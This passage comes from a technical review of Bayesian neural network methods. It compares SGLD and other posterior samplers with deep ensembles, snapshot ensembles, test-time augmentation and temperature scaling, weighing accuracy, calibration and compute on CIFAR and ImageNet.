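Averaging accurate networks that make different mistakes improves predictions, however the networks were obtained. If this is the only reason SGLD beats a single network, the posterior is irrelevant, and the best method is the one that produces such networks with the least computation. Deep ensembles are a good comparison because they average networks without sampling from the posterior.

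### Why independent starts work well

Each network in a deep ensemble is trained by a separate run of ordinary SGD, with different random initial weights and a different random order of minibatches. The loss has many separate low regions, and the initial weights largely determine which one a run ends up in. Networks from different regions tend to misclassify different images. Each step of a sampling chain starts from the previous step's weights, so the chain's samples are positively correlated unless it travels a long way between them.

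A short calculation gives the effect of that correlation. For a given test image, let V be the variance of a trained network's predictions over random starts, summed over classes. The expected Brier score of an average over S independent networks is then

B(S) = B(∞) + V/S

where B(∞) is the score of an endless ensemble. Five networks achieve 80 per cent of the possible improvement and ten achieve 90 per cent. If every pair of networks has a correlation ρ, the last term becomes V[ρ + (1 − ρ)/S], which never falls below ρV. With ρ = 0.1, 100 samples reduce the variance only as much as nine independent networks would, and no number of samples can do the work of more than ten.

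Ashukha and colleagues measured how test error falls as an ensemble grows. They trained 128 networks for each of four architectures on each of the two CIFAR datasets, 1,024 in all. Ensembles of five networks gave 66 to 86 per cent of the reduction in test error that ensembles of 100 gave, which is close to what the formula predicts for the Brier score.

### Snapshots from a single run

A deep ensemble of five networks needs five times the training of a single network. Huang and co-authors proposed snapshot ensembles in 2017 to avoid this. A single run follows the same kind of schedule as cyclical SGLD, but without noise, and the user saves a copy of the weights at the end of each cycle.

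Comparing a snapshot ensemble with cyclical SGLD shows how much the noise contributes. Zhang and colleagues made this comparison with ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, the error was 5.29 per cent for one SGD network, 4.46 per cent for the snapshot ensemble and 4.29 per cent for cyclical SGLD. On CIFAR-100, the errors were 23.61, 20.83 and 20.55 per cent, in the same order.

The cycles and the averaging therefore account for 83 per cent of the improvement on CIFAR-10 and 91 per cent on CIFAR-100. The noise accounts for the rest, which is 17 test images in 10,000 on CIFAR-10 and 28 on CIFAR-100. The sampler's standard errors are 0.06 points, so the noise may well help a little. But these runs used a posterior temperature of about 0.0045, so they provide little evidence of how much the full noise at T = 1 would contribute.

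### The deep ensemble equivalent

A gap in error or negative log-likelihood (NLL) is hard to judge across datasets and architectures. Ashukha and colleagues therefore convert each method's result into a number of independently trained networks. Their deep ensemble equivalent of k samples from a method is

DEE(k) = the smallest l ≥ 1 for which an ensemble of l networks scores at least as well as the k samples

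The score is the log-likelihood after temperature scaling, so errors in confidence that a single constant could correct don't affect the comparison between methods. They fit the constant on half of the test images, score the other half, and average over five random splits. They interpolate between ensemble sizes, so l need not be a whole number.

Their cyclical SGLD used 50-epoch cycles and kept three networks from each, so 10 samples take four cycles, or 200 epochs, and 100 samples take 34 cycles, or 1,700 epochs. Their snapshot ensembles used 40-epoch cycles and kept one network from each, so 50 snapshots take 2,000 epochs. The table gives the deep ensemble equivalent of each.

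| Dataset | Network | 10 cyclical SGLD samples | 100 cyclical SGLD samples | 50 snapshots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 2.6 | 10.5 | 21.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 1.6 | 6.0 | 14.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-164 | 1.8 | 6.7 | 11.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | 1.6 | 4.1 | 30.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG16 | 3.3 | 28.2 | 18.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 2.0 | 12.2 | 4.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-164 | 2.0 | 13.3 | 4.8 |
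| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet | 3.2 | 18.8 | 16.2 |

Ten cyclical SGLD samples performed as well as an ensemble of 1.6 to 3.3 independently trained networks, and 100 samples performed as well as 4.1 to 28.2. With roughly equal training, snapshot ensembles did better on all four CIFAR-10 networks, and cyclical SGLD did better on all four CIFAR-100 networks. This suggests that neither method is generally better. The two methods also differed in learning rate and in how many networks they kept per cycle, so this comparison tests the effect of the noise less directly than Zhang and colleagues' does.

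The score cannot fall below 1, so it hides cases where the average is worse than a single network. On the CIFAR-10 WideResNet, five cyclical SGLD samples score 1.0, although their average has a slightly worse calibrated NLL than a single network (0.128 against 0.124).

The same experiments cast doubt on the size of the gain that Zhang and colleagues found. Zhang and colleagues reduced error by 19 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 13 per cent on CIFAR-100, but Ashukha and colleagues reduced it by only 2 to 5 per cent and 5 to 7 per cent with ten samples. They needed 100 samples and 1,700 epochs to reach reductions of 14 to 20 per cent. Ashukha and colleagues trained their single networks for 300 or 400 epochs, compared with 200 for Zhang and colleagues' baseline, which probably explains part of the difference. The architectures also differed.

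Their settings did not disadvantage the sampler. They found that adding noise in only the last three epochs of each cycle worked much better on CIFAR-10 than the ten epochs Zhang and colleagues had used, so they chose three. They could not reproduce the results for cyclical SGHMC at any momentum setting and left it out.

Some of the gain doesn't require different weights. Test-time augmentation runs one trained network on several randomly cropped and flipped copies of an image and averages the results. With ten copies, a single ResNet-110 had an error of 4.23 per cent on CIFAR-10, against 4.55 per cent for ten cyclical SGLD samples on the unaltered image. For VGG16 the errors were 5.35 and 5.71 per cent. On CIFAR-100 the sampler did better with WideResNet, 17.88 against 18.80 per cent, and with ResNet-164 the two methods were nearly equal. For a user who can run a network ten times per image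 but can't do extra training, augmenting one good network is a serious alternative to sampling.

A better single network can sometimes nearly match averaging over samples. On CIFAR-10, one WideResNet had an error of 3.70 per cent, against 3.66 per cent for 100 cyclical SGLD samples of ResNet-164. WideResNet needs considerably more computation per run, but only one run. On CIFAR-100 the samples did clearly better, with an error of 17.13 per cent against 19.31 per cent.

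### What the training budgets would buy

The main experiments with posterior samples used very different amounts of computation. The last column of this table shows each total divided by the number of epochs used to train the same researchers' single SGD network, which was 200 for Zhang and colleagues and for Wenzel and colleagues, and 500 for Izmailov and colleagues.

| Method | Epochs of training | Networks kept, all run for each prediction | Epochs per kept network | SGD networks the epochs would train |
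|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclical SGLD, Zhang and colleagues | 200 | 12 | 17 | 1 |
| Cyclical sampler with momentum, Wenzel and colleagues | 1,500 | 27 | 56 | 7.5 |
| SGLD chain, Izmailov and colleagues | 10,000 | 900 | 11 | 20 |
| Deep ensemble, Izmailov and colleagues | 25,000 | 50 | 500 | 50 |
| HMC, Izmailov and colleagues | over 60 million | 720 | about 85,000 | about 120,000 |

The HMC total of 61 million passes through the data comes from three chains of 290 iterations each, with 70,248 steps per iteration. One sample took about an hour on 512 Google TPU chips, so a chain took about 12 days.

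Epochs are only a rough common unit, because Izmailov and colleagues used a smaller training set than the others and the networks differ in size. Epochs per kept network can also mislead, because a chain can produce any number of samples by saving more often. The SGLD chain has the fewest epochs per kept network in the table, but its 900 networks are far from independent.

Cyclical SGLD takes the least compute to train, with a budget that would train only one ordinary network. Ashukha and colleagues found that methods that collect networks along a single run match deep ensembles with two to five times fewer training epochs on average, but that the reduction depends heavily on the settings. On the CIFAR-10 WideResNet, 100 cyclical SGLD samples matched an ensemble of 4.1 separately trained networks. The sampler took 1,700 epochs, more than the 1,230 needed to train those networks. On CIFAR-100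 with VGG16, 100 samples matched 28.2 networks, which would take about 11,300 epochs to train separately.

Averaging over SGLD samples takes less training than an equally good deep ensemble but more computation at prediction, up to 25 times as much. ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100 is a typical case. Ten cyclical SGLD samples take 200 epochs and perform as well as two independent networks, which take 600. The sampler saves 400 epochs, or 20 million training images. If processing an image in training takes about three times the computation of a prediction, the saving equals 60 million predictions by one network. But the sampler runs eight more networks than the ensemble for every new image, so the extra computation cancels the saving after 7.5 million images. A research group that tests on 10,000 images stays far below that number, but a photo service could reach it within hours.

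Storing the samples also takes memory. A ResNet-18 with 11.2 million weights takes about 45 megabytes at four bytes per weight, so 12 copies take about 540 megabytes and 900 copies would take about 40 gigabytes.

### A direct comparison, and the newer samplers

Fadel, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *VIKING*, compared SGLD with a deep ensemble while testing their own method, which fits a Gaussian to the posterior. They describe the computing budgets as similar. SGLD ran for 300 epochs. After 50 epochs of burn-in, it took one sample every 50 epochs, for a total of five. The ensemble averaged five separately trained networks, so both methods ran five networks for each prediction. They used a small network of 44,426 weights for handwritten digits (MNIST) and images of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), and a ResNet of 272,378 weights for photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and CIFAR-10.

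| Dataset | One network, accuracy (%) | Five SGLD samples, accuracy (%) | Ensemble of five, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.6 | 99.0 | 99.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.3 | 89.9 | 91.0 |
| SVHN | 94.7 | 69.8 | 96.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.4 | 49.5 | 91.9 |

SGLD beat the single network on the two easy datasets and did far worse on the two harder ones. The ensemble did best on all four. Fadel and colleagues suggest that SGLD needed many more training steps or better tuning. That is plausible, since they used the code of Izmailov and colleagues, whose SGLD run spent 1,000 epochs on burn-in alone. If so, the 49.5 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 reflects a chain that had not yet found good weights, and is not evidence about the posterior average. It does show that SGLD can fail badly with an amount of training that suits an ordinary network.

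The ensemble's result on CIFAR-10 also needs some caution, because its members were probably better trained than the single network in the table. Five networks cut the error by more than half, from 17.6 to 8.1 per cent, whereas in the experiments of Ashukha and colleagues five networks cut it by 15 to 23 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues' plain SGLD got good accuracy within 200 epochs, but most of that run was noise-free SGD training. Their low temperature also saved computation, because the chain didn't have to reach the broad, distant region where most of the T = 1 posterior lies.

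Sommer and colleagues, who tested the microcanonical samplers in 2026, also kept the sampling phase short. With minibatches of 128 images, their 10,000 sampling steps on CIFAR-10 would be about 26 epochs, or a quarter of an epoch for each of the 100 networks kept, not counting any training before sampling. The new sampler and cyclical SGLD differed in accuracy by only half the variation between runs, so the same number of steps gave about the same accuracy.

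Both beat the single network by about three points, which looks very efficient for so few steps, but that network was weak. The comparison with independent networks also remains open, because 100 samples taken 100 steps apart will be strongly correlated.

### Compressing the average into one network

Distillation removes the extra computation at prediction. One trains a new network, the student, to reproduce the averaged probabilities of the samples, and then discards the samples. If pₛ(c | x) is the probability that sample s gives to class c, and q(c | x) is the student's, the student minimises

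−(1/S) Σₛ Σ_c pₛ(c | x) log q(c | x)

If two samples in a two-class problem give the correct class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the loss is lowest at q = 0.6, their average. Because the loss is linear in pₛ, the student can learn from one sample at a time and still approach the average over all of them. *Bayesian Dark Knowledge*, by Korattikara and colleagues, uses this property to train the student alongside the SGLD chain without storing the samples.

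The student needs to be trained on altered or unlabelled images on which the samples differ. On the original training images, the samples mostly agree and give nearly certain predictions, so the student would learn little about the cases where averaging changes the answer. The student learns only the average and loses the disagreement between samples, which some users want as a separate warning that an image is unfamiliar. Tran and co-authors (2020) preserve this disagreement by giving the student one output layer for each member of the ensemble.

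Distillation also reduces the computation a deep ensemble needs for prediction, so it does not favour sampling over ensembling. But it removes the main disadvantage of methods like cyclical SGLD, which need less computation for training but more for prediction. Ashukha and colleagues left distillation out of their comparison to measure the undistilled averages. With a good student network, the number of training epochs would matter much more than the number of samples.

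### Whether sampling within a mode adds anything

Wilson and Izmailov, who defend the Bayesian approach, reply that a deep ensemble takes only one point from each of several modes, whereas the Bayesian average also covers the other good weight settings around each point. They regard deep ensembles as a rough form of Bayesian averaging instead of a rival to it. They report that fitting a Gaussian around each ensemble member, and averaging over samples from all of the Gaussians, improves on the plain ensemble.

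Results from Ashukha and colleagues offer some support. They tested SWAG, a method from Maddox and colleagues that fits a Gaussian to the weights SGD passes through around one solution, then samples from it. Ten SWAG samples performed as well as an ensemble of 1.5 to 4.2 independent networks, and beat ten cyclical SGLD samples in seven of the eight combinations of dataset and architecture. So averaging around one solution helps a single network.

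However, the benefit soon runs out. A hundred SWAG samples performed only as well as 2.0 to 6.0 independent networks, and cyclical SGLD did better than SWAG in all eight cases. Simpler approximations around one solution gained even less. With 100 samples, Laplace approximations matched at most 1.6 networks and variational inference at most 2.6. These scores compare sampling around one solution with a few independent networks, so they don't show whether such sampling would improve an ensemble that already has many members.

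The experiment by Izmailov and colleagues addresses that question more directly, because their ensemble had 50 members. By the formula for independent networks, 50 members achieve 98 per cent of the possible gain, so adding more would barely help. Yet SGLD and HMC were both about one percentage point more accurate than the ensemble, a difference several times the variation between runs. The posterior samples must have contributed something that the SGD ensemble lacked.

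SGLD also does better in this comparison when training computation is equal. Its 10,000 epochs would train 20 SGD networks. If accuracy followed the same 1/S rule as the Brier score, an ensemble of 20 would reach about 88.3 per cent, one percentage point below SGLD's 89.32. However, SGLD used more computation for prediction, running 900 networks for each image, 45 times as many as that ensemble would.

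The SGLD chain in that experiment was so long, though, that it may have moved between modes, as the HMC chains did, rather than staying in one. Mean-field variational inference stays around one solution, so it is a better test of how much averaging within a mode helps. Starting from a trained SGD network, it raised accuracy from 83.44 to 86.45 per cent, while an ensemble of independently trained networks reached 88.49 per cent. Averaging around one solution therefore gave about three of the five points gained by independent training.

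All of these networks were trained without data augmentation, a setting that favours averaging. In Ashukha and colleagues' experiments with augmentation, 100 cyclical SGLD samples never matched 100 independent networks. For ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, the samples had an error of 18.07 per cent, compared with 16.97 per cent for 100 independent networks and 17.59 per cent for only ten. The evidence that posterior sampling adds something beyond ensembling therefore comes mainly from a setting that practitioners avoid. For ordinary training, these results suggest using a few independent networks if there is enough compute to train them, and cyclical SGLD or snapshots if there is not.

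## Whether the gain holds on ImageNet

Two early experiments averaged posterior samples of ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, on ImageNet, a much larger and harder dataset than CIFAR. In both, averaging improved accuracy by a little over one percentage point compared with a standard single network. In one of them, a snapshot ensemble, which adds no noise, was as accurate as the averaged samples.

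### A sampler with a thermostat

Heek and Kalchbrenner (2019), in *Bayesian Inference for Large Scale Image Classification*, believed they were the first to train a network on ImageNet by posterior sampling. Their sampler, ATMC (adaptive thermostat Monte Carlo), builds on SGHMC, which balances friction against injected noise. Minibatch noise upsets that balance by adding heat that the friction does not remove. ATMC corrects for this with one extra number per weight, the thermostat ξ. For a weight with momentum m, in units where m² should average 1:

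dm = −∇Ũ dt − (α + ξ)m dt + √(2α) dB

dξ = (m² − 1) dt

Here ∇Ũ is the minibatch gradient and α sets the strength of the injected noise. If minibatch noise pushes the average of m² above 1, ξ rises and adds friction until the average returns to 1. At that point ξ fluctuates around half the variance of the gradient noise, so nobody has to estimate that variance separately.

An older method, the Nosé–Hoover thermostat, keeps α at a constant D. It corrects for the minibatch noise, but the friction grows with the noise and slows the sampler. If ξ falls below −D, the friction also becomes negative and amplifies the momentum, which Heek and Kalchbrenner found could grow without limit. ATMC instead uses

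α = max(D − ξ, 0)

Suppose D is 10 and the gradient noise has a variance of 6, so that ξ settles near 3. The Nosé–Hoover sampler injects its full noise and has a friction of 13. ATMC lowers its injected noise α to 7, with the minibatches supplying the rest, and keeps the friction at 10. If the gradient-noise variance is 30, ξ is near 15. ATMC then injects no noise and has a friction of 15, compared with 25 for the Nosé–Hoover sampler. According to the paper's text, ATMC's friction is below D in this case, but its formula gives a value above D. If ξ is negative, ATMC injects extra noise and the friction stays at D.

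Heek and Kalchbrenner also limited how far any weight could move in one step. At their initial step size the limit was 0.001, and the average move was about 0.0003. The thermostat is exact only if the gradient noise is equally strong everywhere in weight space and uncorrelated between weights. They expected neither condition to hold, so their samples are still biased, but a smaller step size reduces the bias.

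### Why they removed batch normalisation

Batch normalisation and dropout both add randomness during training. ATMC already adds the noise that sampling requires, and Heek and Kalchbrenner report that combining ATMC with either technique makes the network underfit. They therefore built a version of ResNet without batch normalisation, with three substitutes to keep training stable.

One substitute is the SELU activation function, which pushes the signals in each layer towards mean 0 and variance 1. It also has a non-zero gradient everywhere, which may help the sampler move. Another is to start the last layer of each residual branch at a small scale, so that the signals do not grow with depth. The third is weight normalisation, which stores each group of incoming weights as a direction and a length. The direction vector's own length has no effect on the network's output, but it changes the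 effective step size, so a prior keeps it close to 1.

An SGD network without batch normalisation is a weak baseline, so Heek and Kalchbrenner compared the sampler with SGD networks trained with and without it. "Average" in the table means the averaged prediction of the networks saved at the end of each step-size cycle.

| Method | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ImageNet NLL | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 NLL |
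|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD without batch normalisation | 70.9 | 1.24 | 91.5 | 0.370 |
| SGD with batch normalisation | 76.2 | 0.947 | 94.4 | 0.243 |
| Nosé–Hoover, one sample | 73.1 | 1.15 | 91.7 | 0.343 |
| Nosé–Hoover, average | 76.4 | 0.941 | 93.5 | 0.211 |
| ATMC, one sample | 74.2 | 1.08 | 92.4 | 0.303 |
| ATMC, average | 77.5 | 0.883 | 93.9 | 0.194 |

On ImageNet, the ATMC average was 6.6 points more accurate than an SGD network of the same design. Half of that gain came from averaging, and the other half was present in a single sample, probably because the sampler's noise did some of the regularising that batch normalisation would otherwise have done.

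The lead falls to 1.3 points, or about 650 of the 50,000 validation images, against the network with batch normalisation, which is the one people would use. The lead also depends on the sampler, as the Nosé–Hoover average was only 0.2 points ahead of the same baseline.

On CIFAR-10 the ATMC average had a clearly better NLL than the network with batch normalisation but was half a point less accurate. A single ATMC sample was 2.0 points less accurate than that network on both datasets. Averaging raised accuracy by 3.3 points on ImageNet but only 1.5 on CIFAR-10, where there were far fewer errors left to remove.

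### What the ATMC average cost

The sampler ran for 1,000 epochs on ImageNet, while the SGD baseline converged in 90. An epoch of ATMC took about as long as an epoch of SGD on the same network, and batch normalisation added roughly 20 per cent to the time per epoch. The sampler therefore took about nine times as long to train as the baseline. With 20-epoch cycles and collection starting after epoch 150, the final average covers about 43 networks, and every prediction requires running all of them.

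The average matched the batch-normalised network's accuracy of 76.2 per cent after 240 epochs, when it would have contained about five networks. The remaining 760 epochs added 1.3 percentage points. If accuracy followed the 1/S rule for independent networks, five networks would have given about 80 per cent of the gain from averaging, but they gave about 60 per cent. Correlation between the samples or poorer samples early in the run could explain the shortfall.

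Heek and Kalchbrenner also did not sample the posterior that Bayes' rule defines, which has temperature T = 1. Wenzel and colleagues established that the sampler ran at a posterior temperature of 1/5, which is still much closer to 1 than the 0.0045 that Zhang and colleagues used.

HMC, the accurate sampler used as a reference on CIFAR-10, would take too much computation to serve as one on ImageNet. ImageNet has 31 times as many images as the HMC runs of Izmailov and colleagues used, and at the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels, each image has 49 times as many pixels. One pass through it would need very roughly 1,500 times the computation, even with a network no larger than theirs, and their runs took 61 million passes.

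### The cyclical sampler and the snapshot ensemble

Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with each of four methods for 120 epochs, which is close to the length of ordinary training. The two cyclical methods used three 40-epoch cycles. The sampler kept three networks per cycle, nine in all, whereas a snapshot ensemble normally keeps one per cycle. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose correct class is among the network's five most probable classes.

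| Method | Accuracy (%) | Top-5 accuracy (%) | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 76.05 | 92.78 | 0.9595 |
| SGHMC | 76.27 | 92.99 | 0.9308 |
| Snapshot ensemble | 77.14 | 93.34 | 0.8941 |
| Cyclical SGHMC | 77.11 | 93.52 | 0.8882 |

On ImageNet, cyclical SGHMC made 4.5 per cent fewer errors than SGD with momentum, a smaller relative gain than the 17 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 11 per cent on CIFAR-100. ResNet-50 fits ImageNet's training images much less closely than ResNet-18 fits CIFAR's, even though it has roughly 25 million weights, about 20 for every training image. That leaves less overfitting for averaging to remove.

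The snapshot ensemble was 0.03 points more accurate than the sampler, a difference of 14 images. The sampler had a better NLL, but the snapshot ensemble achieved 92 per cent of the sampler's improvement over the single network. The sampler's lead in NLL and top-5 accuracy could come from its noise or from its additional networks, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

Plain SGHMC beat SGD with momentum by 0.23 points. Zhang and colleagues give no error bars for ImageNet, but Ashukha and colleagues found a spread of 0.15 points between separately trained ResNet-50 networks, so a gain this small could be luck. The one-point gains of the two cyclical methods are too large to be luck.

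### The same computation spent on independent networks

The ATMC run took 1,000 epochs, enough to train eleven ordinary networks for 90 epochs each. Neither Heek and Kalchbrenner nor Zhang and colleagues compared their samplers with a deep ensemble on ImageNet, so the evidence on how the two compare there is indirect.

The snapshot ensemble reached 77.14 per cent accuracy and an NLL of 0.894 in 120 epochs, whereas the ATMC average reached 77.5 per cent and 0.883 in 1,000 epochs. ATMC gained about a third of a percentage point with eight times the training and perhaps fourteen times as many networks at prediction. The exact gap is uncertain because the two experiments used different code and different versions of ResNet-50, but ATMC clearly used much more computation.

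Deep ensembles, which combine independently trained networks, usually do better than the same number of snapshots. Ashukha and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet for 130 epochs each, with a mean error of 23.81 per cent. Each network took about five and a half days on a single Nvidia V100 processor, or about 275 processor-days for all 50. Deep ensembles had a better log-likelihood after temperature scaling than every alternative tested with the same number of networks at prediction, on both ImageNet and CIFAR. Snapshot ensembles soon stopped improving with more snapshots on ImageNet, but not on CIFAR. Ashukha and colleagues attribute this to poorly chosen settings for the learning-rate cycles.

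Three independent networks, trained for 270 epochs in total, would therefore probably do at least as well as the three snapshots. Eleven would probably match or beat the ATMC average with the same amount of training and about a quarter of the computation at prediction. These are inferences from separate experiments, and a direct comparison could contradict them.

Test-time augmentation is an even stronger competitor on ImageNet than on CIFAR, because ImageNet pictures are large enough for random crops to differ a great deal. After temperature scaling, Ashukha and colleagues found that a single ResNet-50 averaged over random crops performed close to a deep ensemble that had as many networks as there were crops but saw only the central crop. Instead of running 43 networks per image, one could therefore run a single network on 43 crops, with no extra training. Giving each ensemble member a different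 crop also improved the calibrated log-likelihood for every method they tried on ImageNet, with no extra computation.

### Sampling only the last layer

Sampling every weight of a very large network takes a lot of computation, and the samples take a lot of storage. Brosse, Riquelme and colleagues (2020), in *On Last-Layer Algorithms for Classification*, avoid most of this by sampling only the last layer of a trained network. They pass every training image through the network once, save the features that enter the last layer, and run SGLD on that layer, starting from its trained weights. A last layer that turns 4,032 features into 1,000 classes has about 4 million weights. Each prediction needs one pass through the large network, plus one small matrix multiplication for each sample.

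Their ImageNet experiment put one, two or three dense layers on top of NASNet, a large pretrained convolutional network, and used ten samples. They scored the methods on selective classification, in which the classifier may decline to answer when its confidence is low. The score is the error rate on the images left after discarding the least confident ones, averaged over every possible cut-off, so lower is better. Suppose a classifier gets three of four images right. If the wrong answer is its least confident, the error rates when keeping one, two, three and four images are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, and the score is 0.0625. If the wrong answer is its second least confident, the accuracy is the same, but the error rates are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, and the score is 0.146.

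| Dense layers on top of NASNet | One network | SGD iterates, no added noise | SGLD | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1352 | 0.1007 | 0.1023 | 0.0974 |
| 2 | 0.1032 | 0.0949 | 0.0954 | 0.0924 |
| 3 | 0.1064 | 0.0974 | 0.0975 | 0.0929 |

With one layer, SGLD improved the score by 24 per cent. But adding a second dense layer improved the single network by about the same amount without any averaging, and SGLD then added only 8 per cent. Averaging the iterates of plain SGD did slightly better than SGLD in every row, and dropout left on at prediction time did better than both.

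Theory predicts the near-tie between SGD and SGLD. The energy of a single last layer with a Gaussian prior is convex, and Brosse et al.'s 2018 analysis of constant-step SGLD shows that in this setting the method becomes indistinguishable from SGD as the dataset grows. With ImageNet's 1.28 million training images and a learning rate of 0.01, the injected noise has a standard deviation of about 0.0001 per step.

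The baseline also looks somewhat suspect. Brosse and colleagues report 69 per cent accuracy on ImageNet for their trained network, while the published accuracy of the large NASNet is above 82 per cent. They cropped the images at random, which may account for part of the gap. They also tuned the sampling methods and reported only the best settings, from a single run of each.

On CIFAR-100, full-network SGLD was 67.7 per cent accurate, compared with 70.7 per cent for last-layer SGLD and 70.5 per cent for the single network. It also tended to diverge unless the learning rate was very small. These chains started from a trained solution and used a constant step size with no cycles, so we can infer little from them about the cyclical samplers. Last-layer sampling is safer, but every sample depends on the same features. If those features don't capture what distinguishes two breeds of dog, no choice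 of last-layer weights can recover it.

### Stronger single networks

Since these experiments, the accuracy of single networks on ImageNet has risen by far more than averaging gained in any of them. In 2021 Wightman and co-authors trained one ordinary ResNet-50 to 80.4 per cent in 600 epochs, mainly by using stronger augmentation and regularisation. That is 2.9 points above the ATMC average, and it took less training and only one network at prediction. By 2022 much larger networks, pretrained on huge collections of other images, had passed 90 per cent.

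Averaging would probably still help with a better baseline, since an average of several networks with 80 per cent accuracy would probably beat one of them. But the better baseline makes the older comparisons a poor guide to the size of the gain. The three sampling studies used convolutional networks, and the two that sampled every weight did so at temperatures below 1, so their results are little help in predicting what SGLD would add to a vision transformer or a large language model.

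The newer training methods are also awkward to use with a sampler. One common technique blends pairs of training images and their labels in the same proportions, so a term in the loss no longer corresponds to one observed image with one observed label. A sampler can still use that loss as an energy, but the resulting distribution is not the posterior of any obvious model. Heek and Kalchbrenner gave up batch normalisation to keep their likelihood and their noise under control, and their SGD network did 5.3 points worse without it. Giving up the newer methods as well would widen the gap that averaging has to close.

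## Whether averaging improves calibration more than rescaling one network

Besides improving accuracy, averaging usually gives less overconfident probabilities than a single network does. But temperature scaling a single network also reduces overconfidence, and takes almost no computation. A fair test of averaging therefore compares it with a temperature-scaled single network.

### Why averaging lowers confidence

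Each network's probability for any class c is at most its confidence, so the mean probability for c, even if the average ranks c first, is at most the mean confidence:

max_c (1/S) Σₛ pₛ(c | x) ≤ (1/S) Σₛ max_c pₛ(c | x)

The two sides are equal only if all S networks have the same top class. Suppose three networks give three classes the probabilities (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) and (0.20, 0.70, 0.10). Their mean confidence is 0.80, but their average prediction is (0.63, 0.30, 0.07), which has a confidence of 0.63. Averaging only the first two networks, which have the same top class, would not have lowered confidence.

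Averaging lowers confidence and usually raises accuracy, and both changes shrink the gap between them when the networks are overconfident. Suppose the members have a mean confidence of 0.92 and an accuracy of 0.85. If averaging lowers confidence by 0.04 and raises accuracy by 0.03, both become 0.88, and the average is calibrated overall. If the members had started with both at 0.85, the same changes would leave the average underconfident by 7 points, with a confidence of 0.81 and an accuracy of 0.88. The size of the correction depends on how much the networks disagree, which need not match how overconfident they were.

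### Rescaling step by step

Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues proposed in 2017, divides every logit z_c of a trained network by the same positive constant τ before the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p(c | x) = exp(z_c/τ) / Σₖ exp(z_k/τ)

A value of τ above 1 flattens the probabilities and a value below 1 sharpens them. With logits of 4, 1 and 0, the network gives probabilities of 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02 at τ = 1, and 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10 at τ = 2. The classes stay in the same order, so accuracy cannot change. (The constant τ acts on the outputs of a finished network, whereas the posterior temperature T changes which weights the sampler visits.)

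To fit τ, one runs the trained network once on held-out images, stores the logits, and finds the τ that minimizes the negative log-likelihood (NLL) on those images. The NLL is convex in 1/τ, so a one-dimensional search finds the best value within seconds. The same τ then applies to every new image.

Suppose a two-class network's logits differ by 4 on every image, giving it a confidence of 0.98, but it is right only 80 per cent of the time. Its NLL is 0.818. Dividing the logits by the best τ, about 2.9, lowers the confidence to 0.80 and the NLL to 0.500 without changing any predicted class. Guo and colleagues used this rescaling on a 110-layer ResNet and reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 4.6 to 0.8 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 16.5 to 1.3 per cent on CIFAR-100.

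One constant cannot correct every kind of calibration error, though. Suppose a two-class network has a confidence of 0.98 on 30 per cent of images, where its accuracy is 0.88, and a confidence of 0.75 on the rest, where its accuracy is 0.80. It is overconfident on the first group and underconfident on the second. The τ with the lowest NLL is 1.33, which reduces the NLL from 0.501 to 0.491. But it makes the larger group more underconfident, and the ECE rises from 0.065 to 0.094. *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025) proves more generally that a change of scale can improve the NLL and make calibration worse when miscalibration differs between confidence levels.

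Averaging could in principle improve calibration more than rescaling one network, because it lowers confidence only on images where the networks disagree. Experiments are needed to determine how often it does so in practice.

### Why likelihoods need rescaling before comparison

Raw NLL depends on both how well a method separates the classes and how well the scale of its logits suits the test data. Ashukha and colleagues argue that only the first should count, since anyone can correct the scale afterwards. They therefore rescale every method, including ensembles, and compare the resulting "calibrated log-likelihoods". They warn that without this step, the ranking of methods can be close to arbitrary.

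In one ImageNet experiment, each member of a deep ensemble received a different random crop. This raised accuracy and improved the calibrated log-likelihood but worsened the uncalibrated log-likelihood. The ensemble had been nearly calibrated, and the extreme crops upset the scale of its predictions, while milder crops did not.

Rescaling by a single constant, τ, also removed much of the apparent advantage of several approximate Bayesian methods in estimating uncertainty. On three of the four CIFAR architectures, ordinary networks mostly matched variational inference, dropout and a Laplace approximation when each method used its best τ.

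Cyclical SGLD kept more of its advantage after rescaling. Ashukha and colleagues found that averaging ten samples was equivalent to a deep ensemble of 1.6 to 3.3 networks when both were rescaled, so the averages beat a rescaled single network on all eight combinations of dataset and architecture. This is the most direct evidence that averaging SGLD samples does more than correct the scale. But calibrated log-likelihood has a correlation above 0.95 with accuracy across their models, which is stronger than before rescaling. The remaining gain therefore probably comes mostly from classifying more images correctly, and less from better confidence estimates.

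### How well calibrated posterior averages are

Izmailov and colleagues found that a single SGD network had the worst ECE on both CIFAR datasets. On CIFAR-10 it was very overconfident, while every averaging method they plotted was underconfident. SGLD was slightly less confident than HMC and followed HMC's calibration curve more closely than deep ensembles did. Deep ensembles and mean-field variational inference were the best calibrated on CIFAR-10, although HMC was more accurate than either.

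So the closest approximation to the Bayesian average was not the best calibrated. Averaging likely overcorrected, which happens when the averaged networks disagree more than is needed to offset their overconfidence. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the standard likelihood assumes too much label noise, which would also lead to underconfidence on cleanly labelled images. Under either explanation, a τ below 1 should improve the calibration of the HMC and SGLD averages, and a τ above 1 should improve that of the SGD network. Izmailov and colleagues compared the methods without rescaling, so their calibration results show only that averaging beats an uncorrected network.

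*Low-Precision Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Zhang, Wilson and De Sa, 2022) gives exact figures for a ResNet-18, and its SGD baseline was much stronger.

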